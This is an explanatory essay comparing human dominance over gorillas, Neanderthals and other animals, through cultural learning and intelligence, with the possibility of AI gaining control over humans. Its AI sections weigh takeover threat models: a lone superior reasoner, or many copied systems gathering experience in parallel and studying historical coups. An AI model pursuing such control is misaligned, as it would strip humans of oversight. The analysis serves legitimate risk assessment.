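The two explanations predict different results when humans and apes take the same tests. If humans just have better all-round brains, they should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. If they have special skills for learning from each other, young children should lead on social tasks well before they lead on tasks about objects. According to this second explanation, the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, these social skills appear early in childhood, and children use them to learn what their group knows and so acquire most other distinctively human abilities.

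*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the hypothesis on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not read and had not been to school. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average.

Every participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a demonstrated solution, use a hint to find a reward, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. "Theory of mind" means understanding what others see and want.

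| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many of the social tasks right. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis and no support for the idea that humans are just more intelligent in general.

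The tie is fragile because it depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant attempted only once. In that task, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Without the stick task, the children would average about 80 percent on causality and the chimpanzees about 63, and the children would lead on physical tasks overall by about 73 percent to 67. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the special human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the brain explanation.

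The social result is more reliable, though about two-thirds of the gap comes from social learning, which the researchers measured with only three trials. On communication and theory of mind alone, the children would still lead by roughly 69 to 49. People also designed and ran all the tests, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better when another ape replaced the experimenter. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects.

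A larger problem is that the children may have been too young to show an advantage in physical reasoning that develops later. Adults are far better at it than chimpanzees, but a test of toddlers can't show why. Adults may have learned it from other people, or their brains may have developed the ability after toddlerhood regardless of teaching. Wobber (2014) notes that humans and apes are much more alike in the abilities that infants develop in their first few months than in those that appear later.

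Neither social skill nor brain size alone seems to be enough to give a species control over others. Dogs have not gained such control, although they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, according to Herrmann and colleagues. Ravens have brains a small fraction of the size of great apes' brains but match them on both kinds of task, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

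### A puzzle box with three stages

Herrmann and colleagues tested participants one at a time, so their study could not show whether a group would build on its members' discoveries. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested groups of chimpanzees, of capuchin monkeys, and of children aged three and four. Each group was given a box with three stages that had to be solved in order. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial led to the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win stickers that got larger and more attractive.

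The animals had much more time but got much less far:

| | Time with the box | Reached the second stage only | Reached the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| About 20 capuchins in one group | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 35 children in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 4 | 15 |

Dean and colleagues then trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages. The other chimpanzees did not do much better, even with an expert to watch.

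The children treated the box as a shared activity. They taught each other 23 times, always by speaking, as when one child told another which button to push. They also gave away 215 of the stickers they had won, while no chimpanzee or capuchin volunteered food. Only the children copied the previous player's move more often than not. All 15 children who reached the third stage had copied in this way, been taught or received gifts, and most had at least two of these forms of help. Of the eight children who solved nothing, seven had none of these.

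Dean and colleagues tested four other explanations of why animals don't build on discoveries. Thieves might take away the reward for inventing, dominant animals might keep others away from the box, the group might ignore low-ranking inventors, or animals might settle for the first solution they find. The data supported none of these explanations. Individuals who lost more rewards to thieves did better, perhaps because successful individuals had more rewards to steal.

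The comparison has weaknesses. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether the children would have been so generous if they had been working for candy. She adds that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other, and may just need longer to invent and spread something new. She thinks humans are much better at cumulative culture, but doesn't accept that chimpanzees have none.

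The link between help and success is also hard to interpret. All 15 of the most successful children came from five of the eight groups. A child in a friendly and capable group would receive more help and also see more solutions, so help and success would be correlated even if the help itself did little. Dean and colleagues tested no child alone, so they can't say whether the third stage was beyond a single child. A later paper is titled *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning: case not closed*.

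### Other animals accumulate too

Dean and colleagues wrote in their study that no animal had unambiguously shown a tradition growing more complex over time, but that claim has become harder to defend. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that researchers now largely agree that all great apes have cultures. Researchers still disagree about how apes learn them. Sceptics think that each chimpanzee more or less reinvents a technique after others draw its attention to the right place or object. If so, ape traditions can never go beyond what one ape could invent.

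For *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) installed a kind of vending machine at a sanctuary in Zambia. It gave out peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting in the ball, and pushed it shut. Over three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees in two groups worked this out, though both groups broke off the lid and took peanuts. The researchers then taught one female in each group. Fourteen others learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successes.

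This is good evidence that chimpanzees can copy something they would not have invented, but the copying was slow and unreliable. One chimpanzee, Renate, watched others succeed 406 times but never did so herself. The chimpanzees also only passed on a human design, and nobody saw them improve it.

There is indirect evidence that wild chimpanzees improve their techniques. In the Congo region, they dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fish out the termites with a plant stem they have chewed into a brush. Cassandra Gunasekaram and her colleagues compared such techniques, and the animals' genes, across 35 sites in Africa. According to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, populations that are now far apart were most likely to share techniques that need several tools if their genes showed past contact. Young females move between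 groups and could have carried the techniques with them. Where one site had a complex toolset and another had only its simpler parts, the genes also pointed to past contact. We would expect this pattern if chimpanzees built the complex toolsets from the simpler ones, but no record survives of them doing so.

Orangutans depend on culture in another way. Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, used more than twelve years of observations to simulate how young orangutans learn what to eat. Wild adults eat about 250 different foods. The simulated young approached that number by the age of independence only if they could learn from others in several ways, including by watching them eat at close range. There were too many foods for one young animal to discover alone in time, even if none was hard to find.

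Even bumblebees can learn behaviour from each other that is too complex for them to invent alone (*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, 2024). So if humans are special, it is probably not because only they have culture or because only their culture accumulates.

*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) argues that other animals also have cumulative culture, but that only human culture is *open-ended*, meaning that it apparently never has to stop developing. Leafcutter ants have handed down their fungus gardens for millions of years, and humpback whale songs become more complex as they spread, but these traditions eventually stop developing. Chimpanzee tools fit this pattern so far. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, nobody has found chimpanzees building up techniques beyond three-part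 tools.

Thomas Morgan suspects that animal traditions can't grow past a certain length because animals can't imagine long sequences of steps or goals within goals. His example of such a sequence, in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), is making breakfast for his sons. He has to get out the pots, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve them, and each of these jobs has its own steps that must happen in order. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the culture explanation depends on a difference in individual minds.

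### Explorers who lacked local knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Part of his evidence comes from European explorers stranded in places where other people lived comfortably. Sir John Franklin's expedition left England in 1845 to look for a route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships, and all the men died in a region where Inuit families had long raised children. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, explains that such explorers starved because they did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothing.

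Intelligent explorers with every reason to think hard failed to work out, in the time they had, what the Inuit had learned from their parents. Both groups had the same kind of brain, so a difference in brains can't explain why only the Inuit could live in the Arctic.

Henrich also uses the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that long soaking and toasting make it edible. A cook who skipped some of the work might taste nothing wrong, because cyanide can be harmful in amounts too small to detect. An intelligent person who trusted their own judgement could therefore do worse than someone who just followed tradition. The same article argues that many people of modest ability, inventing and selecting solutions over generations, can do better than any single genius.

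Laboratory experiments support this. Researchers have had chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, with each person learning from the one before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that designs can improve along such a chain even when nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the more successful versions.

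These cases show that human ability depends heavily on inherited knowledge, but they compare humans with other humans, so they can't show how much the human brain contributes. The ancestors of the Inuit invented igloos, and it isn't obvious that chimpanzees would have done so however long they lived in the Arctic. *Limits to Learning* goes further than the evidence when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". Even the toddlers in Herrmann's study, who had been speaking for only a year, were far better than older apes at learning from a demonstration.

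### Why did it take so long?

Timing is another problem for the brain explanation. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but the biggest changes in how people live, from farming to cities and industry, came in roughly the last 10,000. For about 97 percent of their history, humans had large brains but far less power than they have now. If brains alone brought control, it should have come much sooner. *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) argues that genes change too slowly to explain such a sudden shift, and that cultural evolution can work faster.

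A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a long delay could arise without any change in brains. Suppose each generation forgets a share *f* of the techniques it inherits and adds new ones equal to a share *n*. If one generation has *K* techniques, the next has

*K* × (1 − *f* + *n*).

If each generation forgets 1 percent of its techniques and adds 0.9 percent, the total slowly shrinks. If it adds 1.1 percent, the total grows by 0.1 percent per generation. With 25-year generations, doubling takes about 17,000 years, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. But over 300,000 years the total grows about 160,000-fold, and half of the final total is added in the last 17,000 years.

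So the delay is evidence against the idea that a modern brain brings power quickly, but not against the idea that humans needed one. Slightly cleverer individuals might have made the difference between adding 0.9 percent and 1.1 percent. Slightly better teaching would have had the same effect, since forgetting 0.8 percent while adding 0.9 gives the same growth. Both explanations fit the calculation, and real history was less steady. Populations have sometimes lost technologies, and Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture* mentions demographic change as a suspected cause.

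Contact between groups may have mattered too. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) ran a computer experiment in which people and simulated learners made virtual objects. Groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. Large, partly connected groups did best, presumably because separate subgroups tried different things before sharing them. Derex and Boyd suggest that a change in how ancient groups mixed could have triggered recognisably modern behaviour. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Gunasekaram's team similarly proposes that limited contact produced only a few cases of cumulative culture among chimpanzees, while early humans moved between groups more and came to depend on what they exchanged.

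Luck may have played a part as well. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, represent a society's problems as a string of 0s and 1s and its culture as another string. The closer the match, the better the culture works:

effectiveness = 1 − (edits needed to turn one string into the other ÷ length of the longer string).

If the string for a society's problems is 1010 and the string for its culture is 1000, one edit makes them match, so effectiveness is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Longer strings stand for more complex problems and cultures. A society that takes on more complex problems can gain more resources, but a complex culture also takes more resources to maintain, and a poor match between problems and culture can ruin the society. Most of the simulated societies ran out of resources. Endless growth was extremely rare and happened only when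 problems and culture evolved together. If real societies work like this, people with modern brains might easily have stayed at a Stone Age level for much longer. But how rare such growth is in the model depends on its assumptions, so the model can't show how lucky humans were.

### Culture needs capable minds

Defenders of the brain explanation can fairly reply that only certain minds can make use of culture. Access to knowledge is clearly not enough, since gorillas have lived near people for a very long time without taking up farming. Apes raised in human homes tend to get better at learning from others, as Kalan and Tennie report, but none has joined human culture the way an ordinary child does.

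*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) suggests why there might be a threshold. In its model, animals that know little give each other such poor cues that copying isn't worthwhile, so social learning takes hold only when individuals are already fairly capable. The paper likens this to earlier findings that cumulative culture appears only once individual problem-solving passes certain levels. Derex and Boyd found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations in their experiment, even though groups outperformed individuals. *Beyond social learning* argues that cumulative culture depends as critically on flexible thinking as on accurate copying.

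A threshold would help explain how a modest difference between minds could lead to an enormous difference in power. Traditions would stall among apes just below it but keep growing among apes just above it, so the later gap in power would be a poor measure of how far apart their minds were.

Human bodies probably mattered too. The writer Magnus Vinding, who doubts that the human leap could be repeated, complains that the brain often gets all the credit. His *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* argues that humans took over the world with a set of tools that also included upright walking, vocal cords and skilful hands. A brilliant animal without hands or speech would have trouble making an axe or teaching others to make one. This is fair, but it doesn't show that culture alone explains human control, because chimpanzees have hands and have not built up anything like human technology.

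*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two theories of why human brains tripled in size so quickly, even though large heads make childbirth harder. In one, people needed bigger brains to outwit each other, which made their rivals need bigger brains too. In the other, people who could learn more of the growing stock of useful knowledge had an advantage, and they added to that stock. If the cultural theory is right, the large brain is partly a product of culture, so it makes little sense to ask whether brains or culture gave humans control over other apes.

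The most plausible account combines these explanations. Some difference in individual minds, probably in learning from others and in handling long sequences of steps, let human culture keep growing when other animals' cultures stalled. That growth gave humans most of their power. This supports the premise that humans dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities, since teaching, imitation and language are all cognitive. But it doesn't suggest that humans dominate because a lone human can outthink a lone gorilla, since a person without any inherited knowledge couldn't decide what happens to a forest.

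### What each explanation implies for AI

If individual reasoning was decisive, the danger would come from a single AI system that reasons far better than any person. Even without others of its kind, it could control humans as humans control gorillas. People worried about losing control should then watch how well the best system plans and solves problems.

Human history gives little reason to expect that one mind could overpower many others through intelligence alone. *Limits to Learning* points out that people with exceptional IQs don't become unstoppable, and that a modest number of ordinary people can resist them. Presidents have power because others carry out their orders. This is weak evidence about a machine that might exceed the cleverest human by much more than that person exceeds the average, but it is most of the evidence human history provides.

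If collective learning was decisive, one brilliant system matters less than many systems that copy and share what they learn. A person needs about twenty years to absorb a fraction of what their society knows, and most of that learning is lost when they die, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI system exactly, including everything it has learned. In the calculation above, a group that added 1.1 percent per generation and forgot nothing would double its stock of techniques in about 63 generations instead of about 690, and a generation of software could be shorter than 25 years.

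AI systems also don't have to begin where early humans did. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) connect human achievement to huge communities of knowledge that depend on language, especially writing. They observe that chatbots can use language about as well as people and contain, "in some sense, all human knowledge". AI companies train their systems on human libraries, which gorillas could never learn from. Humans therefore don't have exclusive knowledge to protect them from AI, as they do with other apes. But they still have access to that knowledge, and can also learn from whatever AI systems discover and share.

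*Limits to Learning* uses the culture explanation to argue for less worry. The essay says that knowledge comes from trying things in the real world, and that most attempts fail. An AI that wanted to take over the world would have no experience of doing so, and would have to practise where people could see it fail. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it could play against itself without limit, and nobody can rehearse a takeover of the real world that way.

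This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine could reason its way to power in one step. It is less convincing against many systems that share their results, because they could gather experience in parallel while doing ordinary jobs, and all of them could learn from one system's failure. They could also study the many frauds, coups and conquests in human history. The essay itself argues that groups learn from reality much more effectively than individuals do, which is a reason to take large groups of machines seriously.

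Still, a million copies of one AI system would not equal a million people. Identical copies may tend to try the same ideas and make the same mistakes, whereas Derex and Boyd's groups did best when only partly connected. In the 2026 model of social learning, agents that already know a lot have little need to copy each other, so very capable systems might gain less from sharing than early humans did. AI systems would also have to be willing to share. The children in Dean's study handed out stickers and told each other which button to push, while the chimpanzees worked for themselves. AI systems with rival owners or conflicting aims might behave more like the chimpanzees, unless someone designed them to cooperate or they found that cooperation served their aims.

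## What has human control meant for gorillas and other animals?

Surveys of wild gorillas are one way to check Bostrom's claim that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Biologists recognise two species, the western and the eastern gorilla, and divide each into two subspecies. Only one of the four subspecies is clearly growing in number.

| Subspecies | Latest estimate | Trend |
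|---|---|---|
| Western lowland (western) | 361,900, from surveys in 2003–2013 | Fell about 2.6 percent a year from 2005 to 2013 |
| Cross River (western) | Roughly 300 | Probably falling |
| Grauer's (eastern) | Fewer than 7,000 | Fell about 60 percent in some 20 years |
| Mountain (eastern) | 1,063, from counts in 2015 and 2018 | Rising |

The western lowland total comes from *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018), which used surveys of 59 sites in five countries to model the number of gorillas across the whole range. The surveys took 61,000 person-days of fieldwork. The rate of decline comes from *Gorilla gorilla ssp. gorilla (amended version of 2016 assessment)*, by Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues, an entry in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of extinction risk.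 At that rate, the population halves in about 27 years. If the rate has held since 2013, about 258,000 western lowland gorillas remain in 2026, though nobody has counted them.

Population estimates for Grauer's gorilla, which lives in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, have changed a lot. IUCN (2016) reported in its Red List update that the subspecies had lost 77 percent of its population since 1994, when there were 16,900. That matches an estimate of 3,800 survivors. Researchers then surveyed forests they had not been able to reach before and raised the estimate to 6,800, according to WCS's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*. The new figure puts the loss since 1994 at about 60 percent. The estimate rose because the earlier one had missed thousands of animals, not because the population had recovered.

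### Hunting, forests, mines and Ebola

Hunting is the most widespread threat to gorillas, followed by logging, farming and mining, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *The APES Atlas*, which summarises reports from 70 gorilla sites from 2015 to 2025. The atlas ranks threats by how many places they affect, and ranking them by how many gorillas they kill might give a different order.

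The causes are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A new road that lets loggers into a remote forest also lets hunters in. In the range of Grauer's gorilla, armed groups control many small mines, and hunting and an illegal trade in wild meat have grown up around them. War has also made firearms easier to get there, as Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* describes. IUCN's *Regional action plan for the conservation of western lowland gorillas* lists demand for wild meat, weak law enforcement, corruption and easier access to the forest as causes.

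Ebola has killed gorillas much faster than hunters have. Outbreaks near the border between Gabon and the Republic of Congo from 2001 to 2003 killed about 80 percent of the great apes there, according to *A review of Gabonese gorillas and their pathogens*. *The genetic impact of an Ebola outbreak on a wild gorilla population* (Fontsere, Frandsen and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 5,000 gorillas were killed at the Lossi sanctuary in 2002 and 2003. In 2004, the disease reached Odzala-Kokoua National Park. About 340 of the gorillas researchers were monitoring there disappeared within six months, and the death rate was 95 percent.

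Researchers have to infer most of these deaths from missing animals, because a gorilla's body rots away in about a month in tropical forest. In one affected area of 3,000 square kilometres in Gabon, people found only 64 carcasses in eight months, including those of chimpanzees and small antelopes. At Odzala-Kokoua, researchers assumed that gorillas had died of Ebola if they had seemed healthy and then vanished during the outbreak. Some may have wandered off, but entire groups went missing at once.

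These deaths had little to do with human intelligence. Ebola also kills about half of the people who catch it, and nobody could stop it from spreading among the apes. But people may have made outbreaks more likely. *Recovery Potential of a Western Lowland Gorilla Population* cites studies suggesting that wildlife diseases are emerging more often because of closer contact with people and changes in climate and land use.

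### How mountain gorillas recovered

In 1981, only 242 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga Mountains, where the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet. By 2010 there were about 480, and the next census found 604, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). The population grew by an average of about 2.7 percent a year, almost the same rate at which western lowland gorillas were declining. The other mountain gorillas live in Uganda's Bwindi forest. In autumn 2026, Ugandan wildlife official Joward Baluku said preliminary results from a new census showed further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

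Their recovery took an unusual amount of work. Rangers patrol the parks and remove snares, staff check on many of the gorillas every day, and vets treat sick and injured ones. Tourists pay to see the gorillas, and nearby communities get a share of the money, which gives them a reason to want the animals around. But tourists can also bring diseases, and Baluku lists infection from humans among the biggest threats.

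The gorillas still depend on this work. In August 2026, IUCN published its first assessment of how close eastern gorillas are to full recovery across their former range. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports scores of 25 percent for mountain gorillas and 15 percent for Grauer's gorillas, and warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. People have used their dominance to protect mountain gorillas, but the gorillas have no say in how long that protection will last.

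Few of the people who harmed gorillas wanted them to die out. Loggers and miners harm gorillas as a side effect of getting timber and ore. Hunters kill them deliberately, but they do it for meat or money and would probably be glad if gorillas were plentiful. The gorillas' history shows that a dominant group can do great harm without any hostility, though not all of the harm was accidental.

Humans have also not acted as one group. Some people shoot gorillas while others risk their lives to guard them, and what happens in each forest depends on which people have more power there. Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits. Conservationists wanted to save the gorillas at Lossi but couldn't. Bostrom's sentence holds up as a comparison, since people affect the future of gorillas far more than gorillas do, but people can't always bring about the future they want for gorillas.

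### Did people kill off the mammoths?

Many of the world's largest land animals died out within roughly the past 50,000 years, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a rhinoceros-sized relative of the wombat. North America lost about 70 percent of its large mammal genera (groups of closely related species), South America about 80 percent, and Australia nearly 90 percent, while Africa lost only about a fifth.

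The American scientist Paul Martin blamed human hunters for the extinction of giant animals, an explanation that became famous as the "overkill" hypothesis. The timing fits fairly well. People reached Australia before the Americas, and Australia lost its giant animals long before the Americas did. Africa's animals had evolved alongside human hunters and may have learned to be wary of them. Earlier ice ages had ended without losses on this scale.

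Islands provide the best evidence that humans drove large animals extinct. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic for thousands of years after they had vanished from the mainland, and ground sloths outlived their mainland relatives on Caribbean islands that people had not yet reached. People settled New Zealand in about the thirteenth century and within roughly two hundred years wiped out the moas, flightless birds, some of which were taller than a person. There was no large change in climate at the time.

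The case is weaker on the continents. The American extinctions came during sharp climate swings at the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have found only about fifteen North American sites with good evidence that people killed or butchered the lost animals, mostly mammoths and mastodons. They have found no sign of hunting for most of the other lost genera. Fossil footprints in New Mexico also suggest that people were in North America more than 20,000 years ago, which would mean they lived beside these animals for about ten thousand years. In Australia, the dates when people arrived and when the animals died out are both uncertain by thousands of years.

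A long period of coexistence doesn't clear the hunters, though, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a herd can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 3.5 percent. The herd then shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, and after *t* years the share that remains is

0.995^*t*.

After 40 years, about 82 percent of the animals are left, and a hunter might not notice the difference. At the same rate, a population of a million would fall to one animal in less than 3,000 years. These numbers are invented, and a real herd might breed faster as it thinned out, or hunters might switch to easier prey. The calculation shows only that light hunting could have been enough to cause extinction, and that it would have left few kill sites for archaeologists to find.

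People most likely caused the island extinctions and contributed to many of those on the continents, while climate made some populations more vulnerable. Other species may have died out because they lost their food. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) attributes the extinction of the sabre-toothed cats to the loss of the large animals they had evolved to hunt. If humans caused these extinctions, they did so with spears and fire, and probably without intending to exterminate any species.

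### The end of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for several thousand years. They are a better example of rival minds than mammoths are, because their brains were about as large as ours and they made tools, used fire and hunted big game.

Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals didn't "flick the off switch to humanity", since they had reasons to. He answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. That may explain the chimpanzees' case, but there is no good evidence that modern humans defeated the Neanderthals by planning better.

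Researchers have several other explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Neanderthals lived in small and often inbred groups, which a few bad winters or a run of childless couples could have wiped out. Modern humans may have had better tools, wider networks of allies or new diseases. Some Neanderthals also joined modern human families, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa still carry one or two percent of Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans didn't always prevail. Some reached the Middle East more than 100,000 years ago but seem to have disappeared from the region, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards.

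Even if modern humans did have an advantage, it may have been small. Suppose the two populations began equal in size and competed for the same land, and modern humans left 2 percent more surviving children per generation. After *g* generations, modern humans would outnumber Neanderthals by

1.02^*g* to 1.

Over 5,000 years, or 200 generations of 25 years, this comes to more than 50 to 1. No individual would have seen one side winning. The Neanderthals could have died out whether the difference in ability was decisive, slight or nonexistent, so their end isn't a clear second example of a cleverer species taking over.

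### Rats and mosquitoes

Humans have tried to suppress some animals and have mostly failed. Rats live in nearly every city despite centuries of traps and poison. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. Rats and mosquitoes are less intelligent than gorillas, so they should have been easier to get rid of if intelligence were all that mattered.

Breeding speed explains much of the difference. A population that can multiply by a factor of *R* in a year shrinks only if something kills more than 1 − 1/*R* of it. For the herd in the earlier example, *R* is 1.03, so killing just over 3 percent is enough. A rat population that could grow tenfold in a year would shrink only if more than 90 percent were killed. Rats also do well on the food and shelter that people provide by accident, while gorillas lose habitat when a forest becomes a farm.

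People have cleared rats from the island of South Georgia and eradicated smallpox. They might wipe out some species of mosquito with genetic engineering if they were willing to accept the risks. Cost and caution therefore partly explain why humans haven't got rid of more pests. Even so, humans clearly dominate gorillas more completely than they dominate mosquitoes. Advocates of the analogy have chosen an animal that is unusually easy to dominate, because it is large, breeds slowly and can't live without its forest.

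Klotz also argues against the idea that intelligence helps species survive. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as humans, without anything like general intelligence. He cites research that found mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because big brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. He also finds no sign that clever species did better in mass extinctions. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, being small, eating many kinds of food and being able to burrow helped animals survive.

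This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't reliably help a species to last. It is weaker evidence about power over others, because a species can last a very long time and still come under another's control. Horseshoe crabs have been around for 450 million years, but people catch them and drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination, and the crabs can't stop them. Klotz also accepts that no earlier species was clever enough to foresee an asteroid, so past extinctions did not test human-level intelligence.

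### Mice, moths and leopards

Carlsmith objects to the idea that intelligence generally brings dominance, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, adds that leopards are presumably less clever than the chimpanzees they live alongside, yet sometimes kill them. Its writer knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest.

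Elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, so an elephant has no reason to control moths even if it could. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test because they do come into conflict, and the cleverer animal doesn't reliably win. There is some evidence that cleverness does give animals power over other species. At Ngogo in Uganda, the number of red colobus monkeys fell by almost 90 percent over about three decades, and researchers mainly blame hunting by chimpanzees. But many predators can reduce their prey like this, including ones that are not especially clever.

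One reader of the post suggests why animals so often stop short of wiping out their rivals. He points to the Hawk–Dove game, a model by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals want something worth *V*. A Hawk always fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or of suffering an injury that costs *C*. If *p* is the share of Hawks in the population, the average results are

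Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

The two are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. If an injury does four times as much harm as the prize does good, only a quarter of the animals will be Hawks. Fighting is therefore often not worth the risk, even for an animal that might win. The model describes contests between animals of the same kind and strength, so it can't directly explain relations between species, but it helps show why an animal with a modest advantage over a dangerous opponent may do better not to fight. This reason to avoid fighting doesn't apply to an animal that can win without risking injury, as a person with a rifle can against a gorilla.

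### Does dominance begin at a threshold?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, where a species can remake its surroundings and so gain power over every species below. An animal below the threshold can be much cleverer than its neighbours and gain little from it. On this view, chimpanzees and elephants are below the threshold, so it is no surprise that they don't dominate mice and moths. The post treats something like this as the best reading of the evidence.

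Brain sizes fit this reply. A chimpanzee's brain is several hundred times as heavy as a mouse's, while a human's is only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans control chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no such control over mice. Brain weight is a crude measure, partly because big bodies tend to have big brains, but it is hard to see how any steady relationship between intelligence and dominance could produce this result.

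The threshold reply also has a cost. Anyone who accepts it can no longer say that AI will dominate humans *because* it is more intelligent, since greater intelligence brings dominance only if it crosses a threshold. Humans are already above the one that separates them from other animals. So the reply can be developed in two ways:

- **There is only one threshold.** Humans and AI would both be above it, and AI's further advantages would be matters of degree.
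- **There are more thresholds higher up.** AI might cross one that humans have not, and humans would then be in the position that chimpanzees are in now.

Both versions fit everything known about animals. Which is more plausible depends on what the threshold is, and readers of the post disagree about that. Several think it is cumulative culture. One of them argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could only do faster what humans already do. Others suggest weapons, or shelter and food storage. Readers also suggest that a further threshold could be the ability to copy oneself, or thinking so fast that humans can't keep up with events.

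Even if there is a single threshold, differences of degree can still be dangerous. Neanderthals were probably above the threshold, or close to it, and they still died out. Human societies are all above it and have often conquered each other, although conquered peoples have usually had far more chance to resist and recover than gorillas have.

Only one species has been seen to cross the threshold. Humans dominate thousands of other species, but these cases are not independent tests, because the same species is dominant in each. A single case is weak evidence. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success from the number of past successes and failures. With one success and no failures, it gives the next case a chance of (1 + 1)/(1 + 0 + 2), or 67 percent, compared with 50 percent before any evidence. If the failures of chimpanzees to dominate mice and leopards and of elephants to dominate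 moths also count, the chance drops to 2/6, or 33 percent.

Neither number is a serious estimate for AI. They differ because one groups AI with humans alone and the other groups it with clever animals in general. The threshold reply is a reason to choose the first group, but people came up with it after seeing which species had gained control, and there is no second case to test it on. The post calls it an open question whether a similar divide could separate AI from humans, and finds no good reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that one will. Still, the human case proves that a species can gain control over others largely through its mental abilities, which is enough to take the possibility seriously.

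## When is an advantage in some abilities enough to take control?

Humans control gorillas despite being physically much weaker, so a machine with serious weaknesses might be able to control humans. That would depend on what the machine was good at and how hard people and other machines tried to stop it. Writers who take this danger seriously agree that AI need not be better than humans at everything, but they disagree about how much ability would be enough.

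### One skill that produces the others

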